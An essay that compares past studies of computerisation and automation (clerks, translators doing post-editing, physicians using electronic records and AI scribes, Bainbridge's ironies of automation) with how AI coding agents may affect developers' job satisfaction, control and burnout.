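Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) is a study of workplaces that were introducing computers. Pulp mill operators used to judge the pulp by its look and feel. After computers arrived, they sat in a control room and judged it from numbers on a screen. Insurance clerks who had worked with paper files and with one another now spent the day at a terminal. Zuboff called this work abstract because people dealt with symbols of a thing instead of the thing itself.

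Alami and colleagues cite Zuboff as showing that workers felt the loss of hands-on skill as a crisis of competence and identity, even though the technology extended what they could do. But Zuboff did not think this had to end badly, because a company could use the new information to teach people to understand the whole process rather than to replace their judgement.

Developers only partly fit Zuboff's account. Code was already abstract, so AI agents don't take away physical contact with the work. They do make some practised skills useless, as an engineer at the Danish company SoftHouse found with his keyboard shortcuts. Zuboff's interviews and observations are good evidence of what losing a skill is like, but they can't show how common that loss was.

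### A customer service office

Robert Kraut, Susan Dumais and Susan Koch came closer to measuring wellbeing in *Computerization, productivity, and quality of work-life* (1989), which examined how a computerised record system affected customer service representatives at a large utility company. The representatives were happier and under less pressure, but their work became less interesting and gave them less chance to use their skills.

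The system would have seemed a success in a study that measured only pressure and a failure in one that measured only skill. Kraut and colleagues concluded that researchers needed other ways of measuring the impact of technology. The case also gives reason not to assume that automation always makes people work harder.

### CT scanners and status

For a study published in 1986, Stephen Barley watched the radiology departments of two hospitals as they began to use the same kind of CT scanner. At one hospital, the technologists who ran the scanner knew more about it than most of the radiologists did, and they came to make many decisions themselves. At the other, the radiologists directed the technologists more closely.

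The machines were alike, so the difference came from who already had the relevant expertise and how people behaved towards one another. If the same is true of coding agents, two companies could buy the same product and end up with different hierarchies. A junior developer who is good with agents might gain influence at one company and only get more tickets at another.

Barley studied status and decisions, so his work doesn't show whether anyone was happier. It does suggest a question that most surveys of developers leave out: whose advice do people now ask for?

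### Translators who correct machine output

Translators are the closest parallel to developers, because machines now produce a first draft of the text translators were trained to write. Correcting that draft is called post-editing. It became common around 2016, when Google and others adopted neural networks for translation, so translators have been post-editing for several years longer than developers have been using AI assistants.

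*Beyond the assembly line* (Girletti, 2024) surveyed 85 salaried linguists at 23 companies' in-house language services in Switzerland between November 2021 and February 2022. The linguists rated their agreement with the same statements on a scale from 1 to 5 for three tasks: translating without machine help, revising a human translation and post-editing machine translation.

| Statement | Translating | Revising a human translation | Post-editing |
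|---|---|---|---|
| The task is creative | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.22 |
| The task is stimulating | 4.49 | 3.71 | 3.20 |
| I control the final quality | 4.28 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| I make good use of my skills | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.04 |
| I feel I am creating a new text | 3.82 | 2.70 | 3.04 |

Post-editing, or correcting machine translations, scored 1.29 points lower for stimulation than translating, a very large difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. But revising a person's translation also scored 0.78 points lower than translating. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from correcting a draft instead of writing one, whether a person or a machine produced the draft. The same survey would be easy to run with developers, who could rate writing code, reviewing a colleague's code and reviewing an agent's code.

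Girletti found that linguists who received a text already translated in full by machine felt more in control of the final quality (4.09) than those who saw machine suggestions in a separate window (3.63). The difference narrowly misses significance in the usual two-sided test, but it is a reason not to assume, when comparing assistants with agents, that a tool that does more necessarily leaves people feeling less in control.

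Freelancers like post-editing even less. In a survey that Girletti cites, they rated their satisfaction with translation at 83 out of 100 and with post-editing at 56. Agencies usually pay less for post-editing, so a freelancer may lose money by properly rewriting a poor machine sentence. Salaried linguists have more say in when to use machine translation, and using it doesn't reduce their pay.

*Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey that places post-editing in the context of translators' wider working lives. It covered 381 freelance members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting in August and September 2024. They scored better than a 2019 sample of UK academics on five of six aspects of working life, including stress and the balance between work and home. They scored worse on control at work, averaging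 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.45 for the academics.

The translators' average agreement with "I enjoy doing post-editing work" was 2.36 out of 5. A third of them did no post-editing, and they may have lowered the average, since people who avoid a task probably dislike it. But even if all of them had chosen the lowest answer, the rest would have averaged only about 3, which is neutral. So the translators who do this work probably dislike it too, on average.

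Translators who did more post-editing tended to feel less suited to their jobs and less in control, and reported lower general wellbeing. Sakamoto and colleagues describe these as effects of post-editing, but their one-time survey can't establish that. Translators who are short of work may accept post-editing because they can't find anything better, and being short of work would itself lower wellbeing. Of the 212 people who left written comments, 78 said they didn't have enough work.

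Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, cite a UK survey in which 36% of 787 translators reported losing work to AI. They also interviewed 19 translators themselves in January and February 2026. Those who worked for agencies or companies often had to use the tools prepared for them, while independent translators chose their own. Many interviewees were willing to use AI but thought only a trained translator should be in charge of it.

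Seven of the 19 translators also described reading or studying the whole text before translating any of it, to get a sense of its terms, tone or feel. A translator who starts from a machine draft can skip this step, and a client who pays less will probably expect them to. Developers who used to explore a codebase before changing it may have lost a similar step.

*Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) describes a survey by Jiménez-Crespo in which 50 translators in the United States expected to have less say over how AI enters their work. This is a forecast from a small group, but it concerns the control that independent translators still have.

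### Physicians and electronic records

Physicians had the opposite experience with their first wave of computers, which gave them more of a task they disliked. *Relationship Between Clerical Burden and Characteristics of the Electronic Environment* (2016) reports a 2014 survey of 6,375 US physicians about electronic health records and computerised order entry, in which physicians enter prescriptions and test requests themselves. Users of either system were less likely to be satisfied with the time they spent on clerical work.

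Users of order entry also had 29% higher odds of burnout after adjustment for age, sex, specialty, practice setting and working hours. Odds are the share of people who are burned out divided by the share who are not, so if half of the physicians without order entry were burned out, 29% higher odds would mean about 56% of those with it were. Electronic records themselves had no association with burnout after adjustment for order entry. On this evidence, the common claim that electronic records burn physicians out is too broad.

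Some record systems are also much harder to use than others. In *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load* (Melnick, Harry and colleagues, 2020), 848 US physicians rated the usability of their record systems at an average of 46 out of 100. Physicians who gave a rating one standard deviation (22 points) higher had a task load about 13 points lower on average, on a scale of 0 to 400. That difference is less than 0.2 standard deviations, and usability accounted for only 3% of the variation in task load, though Melnick and colleagues call the association strong.

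The association with burnout was larger. Among physicians with the same task load, usability scores higher by the same 22 points were associated with about 39% lower odds of burnout. So task load explained less than half of the link between bad software and burnout. Frustration could explain the rest, or burned-out physicians may judge their software more harshly, a common-method bias that also affects surveys of developers.

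### Trials of AI note-taking

Physicians can now use AI scribes for much of their note-writing. The scribe records a consultation and drafts the note for the physician to check. AI scribes, unlike coding agents, have been tested in randomised trials that measured burnout.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the larger of two such trials, which randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Nabla, use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or work as usual for two months.

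| Difference from physicians without a scribe | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (not significant) | −9.5% |
| Work exhaustion, from 0 to 4 | −0.32 | −0.23 (narrowly not significant) |
| Task load, from 0 to 400 | −39.9 | −31.7 (narrowly not significant) |
| Burnout and working conditions, from 10 to 50 (higher is better) | +2.83 | +2.69 |

The abstract omits the minus sign from the 0.32, but the confidence interval, from −0.55 to −0.08, shows that exhaustion fell. DAX users felt less exhausted even though they saved hardly any time. Perhaps talking to a patient is less tiring when the physician doesn't have to remember everything for the note. But the physicians knew which group they were in, which could explain some of the difference. They also used the scribes in only about a third of their visits.

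The other trial, reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), involved 66 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the University of Wisconsin. Three groups started using a scribe at different times, in random order. A similar staggered rollout would suit coding agents. The software company provided no funding.

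Scores on a five-point burnout scale were 0.44 points lower with the scribe. This is a moderate effect, roughly 0.6 of the standard deviation within each group at the start. The share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

Professional fulfilment improved less clearly. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that the share of clinicians with high fulfilment rose from 25.8% to 41.5%, but the average score rose by only 0.14 points, which was not significant. Counting people above a cutoff can make a small shift look large, as it did with Atlassian's ten-hour cutoff. The developers at SAP also more readily credited AI with reducing monotony than with increasing fulfilment.

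The Wisconsin AI scribe relieved clinicians, but it also replaced work done by remote human scribes. The number of practitioners using human scribes has since fallen from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. A study of the clinicians alone would count the change as a gain in wellbeing and miss any effect on the human scribes.

Evidence beyond these two trials is weaker. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, randomised 160 clinicians to use two scribes in different orders. Burnout fell with both scribes, but work outside scheduled hours did not change. Because every clinician used a scribe, the fall in burnout is only a before-and-after comparison.

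*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% among early adopters, but the study had no comparison group and the answers were not anonymous. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout in a pilot at one medical group. Heavy users there saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most clinicians believed they saved hours a week outside clinic time. The two figures cover different people and different kinds of time, but developers have similarly overestimated how much time AI tools save them.

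Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, combined three studies and estimated that AI lowers exhaustion by 0.35 points on a scale of 0 to 4. They describe this as a result about AI note-taking, but one of the studies tested AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Their range for the true effect in a new clinic runs from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33, and they rate the evidence that AI note-taking reduces burnout as low-certainty. AI note-taking tools seem to relieve exhaustion for volunteers over a few months, but nobody knows yet whether the relief lasts.

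### Monitoring and rare hard cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make the remaining work harder. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well and leave people to watch the machine and step in when it fails.

Automation leaves people with two unpleasant tasks. They have to watch for failures that hardly ever happen, which people are bad at, and they have to handle the most difficult cases after losing the easy ones they used to practise on. As the automation improves, failures become rarer and people become less prepared for them.

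Suppose Ruth used to fix 50 faults in the payroll system each year, and an agent now fixes 48 of them. She fixes 96% fewer faults, but her work has probably shrunk by less than that. She still has to read all 48 corrections in case one is wrong. The two faults left to her are probably the hardest, and she has to solve them without having worked through the others.

Gong and colleagues use Bainbridge's argument to interpret results from other medical AI. In one before-and-after study, radiologists took longer to read prostate scans with AI that helped find suspicious areas (23.1 minutes, up from 15.7), and their workload did not fall. In another, the workload reported by staff in a children's emergency department rose from 43 to 57 after they got an AI system that warned of sepsis. None of the studies in the review properly measured the burden of checking, so Bainbridge's explanation is plausible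 but untested there.

A physician who checks an AI-written note remembers what the patient said, whereas a radiologist who gets an unexpected warning has to investigate it. Reviewing an agent's code is more like investigating the warning, unless the developer planned the change in enough detail to know what the code should do. This could help explain why contented developers tend to control their agents closely.

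Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators may wait weeks for something to go wrong. Coding agents make mistakes far more often, so developers get regular practice at catching them. If agents become nearly faultless, her argument will apply to developers more strongly than it does today.

### Technostress questionnaires

Research on office computing also produced a widely used questionnaire on "technostress", a term that dates from the 1980s. Ragu-Nathan, Tarafdar and colleagues published it in 2008, and it sorts the causes of technostress into five kinds. Alami and colleagues argue that all five are still relevant to generative AI in new forms, but some of the individual questions now apply better than others.

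| Cause | What a typical item is about | Does it still fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Technology forces people to work faster | Yes, though managers' expectations may be the real cause |
| Invasion | Technology keeps people in touch with work on holiday | Partly, because it assumes that work contacts the person, whereas developers often prompt an agent in the evening by choice |
| Complexity | People need a long time to understand new technology | Poorly, because typing a request is easy and judging the result is hard |
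| Insecurity | People must keep updating their skills to avoid losing their jobs | Yes, but most other items are about colleagues with newer skills, not a tool that does the job |
| Uncertainty | The organisation's software is always changing | Yes, but nearly every developer would agree, so it can't tell them apart |

The overload items also ask people to blame technology for their workload, which a question that doesn't mention AI would avoid.

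The questionnaire also leaves out much of what developers complain about, including having to answer for code that somebody else's agent wrote and losing the part of the job they liked. According to Alami and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues have since identified seven AI-specific causes of stress across several professions. Researchers studying developers could keep the overload and insecurity items, to compare developers with earlier office workers, and add new ones about accountability and lost tasks.

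### The cases side by side

| Case | Main result | Time with the tool | Who chose it | What it changed | Jobs or work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers in the 1970s | Kraft saw falling skill, but pay and numbers held up | Several years | Managers and programmers | How programmers structured code | No, employment grew |
| Clerks and mill operators | Loss of competence and identity, with some new abilities | Varied | Management | Took over hands-on work, which many valued | Varied |
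| Customer service representatives | Less pressure and more happiness, but duller work | Soon after the change | Management | Took over the handling of records | Those studied kept their jobs |
| Radiology staff | Status changed differently at two hospitals | About a year | Hospitals | Added a new kind of image | Those studied kept their jobs |
| Translators | Post-editing is less enjoyable and less stimulating | About five to eight years | Clients, agencies and employers, or translators themselves | Took over the first draft, which most enjoy writing | Yes, for 36% in one survey |
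| Physicians with electronic records | More burnout with order entry | Often several years | Mostly employers | Added clerical work, which most dislike | No |
| Physicians with AI scribes | Less exhaustion, no clear gain in fulfilment | Two to six months | Employers, with volunteers | Took over note-writing, which most dislike | Not for physicians, but human scribes lost work |
| Developers with AI | Small gains in satisfaction in some surveys, with lost focus or meaning for some | A few years for assistants, less for agents | Developers and employers | Took over liked and disliked tasks | Employment at a record high, with fewer young developers in Denmark |

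No two rows match on all five rules. Translators and physicians with AI scribes differ on all five, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

### What recurs and what does not

The loss of liked tasks is the best-supported pattern. Freelance translators have several reasons to dislike post-editing, including low pay and little choice. The Swiss linguists found post-editing much less stimulating than translating even though it did not reduce their salaries, which helps to separate these reasons. In the physicians' trials, AI took over a disliked task and exhaustion fell.

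Developers are somewhere between physicians and translators. In a study cited in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, developers were most likely to delegate writing tests and documentation, which they enjoyed least, and least likely to delegate building new features, which they enjoyed most. Yet in Vella and Blincoe's own panel, writing code was the activity on which developers most often reported spending less time. Given a free choice, developers would probably use AI much as physicians do, but their jobs may be changing more as translators' jobs did.

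Control over the tool also seems to be linked to satisfaction in both translation and software development. British translators who worked directly with more clients, which gave them more room to negotiate, felt more in control and were more satisfied. Developers who choose what to delegate seem happier too. The evidence is mostly correlational, and success may explain some of the link, because successful people tend to have more control and more to be happy about.

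Increased pressure is less consistent across these cases. Translators have faced lower rates and tighter deadlines, and some developers say their managers now expect more. But the customer service representatives felt less pressure after they got computers, and the physicians' task load fell. When a tool saves time, someone has to decide how to use it. If a client or manager takes all of the saved time, the worker has extra checking to do and gets no relief.

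The earlier cases don't support some broader generalizations. Programmers did not become a cheap, interchangeable workforce, and the same technology had different results in the two radiology departments. The scribe that saved less time relieved exhaustion at least as much as the other, so relief doesn't depend closely on time saved. Wellbeing can also improve in one respect without improving in all, as it did at the utility company. With industrial robots, people who worked with computers similarly kept their autonomy but lost some sense of meaning.

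### Where the comparison fails

The main difference is that many developers chose their AI tools, often before their employers did, and direct them prompt by prompt. A post-editor usually receives a machine-generated draft that someone else requested. A developer can reject the agent's plan, explain the problem again or write the difficult part by hand. The supervisory work that Vella and Blincoe describe begins before any draft exists, so it allows decisions that post-editing does not.

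Developers can also run tests that show within seconds that part of a program is broken, whereas translators have no equivalent way to check whether a sentence sounds right. Tests don't catch everything, but they may make checking less of a strain on attention. Good tests could matter more to a developer's peace of mind than the choice of agent.

Most developers earn a salary, so they don't lose money if they stop to improve what the machine produced, though they may miss a deadline. Freelance developers who charge by the project are closer to translators, and surveys should report their answers separately.

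Earlier tools also stayed the same long enough for people to get used to them. A clerk might work with one record system for ten years. Most of Vella and Blincoe's panel changed their combination of AI tools within six months, so the time translators and physicians took to adapt is a poor guide to how long developers will need.

These differences are smaller for some developers than for others. A developer who spends the day reviewing changes made by colleagues' agents, with no say in the prompts and a target for how many to approve, is doing work much like post-editing. If developers are going to have the same experience as translators, it should appear first among these reviewers. Researchers could identify them in company records now and compare them with colleagues who write their own prompts.
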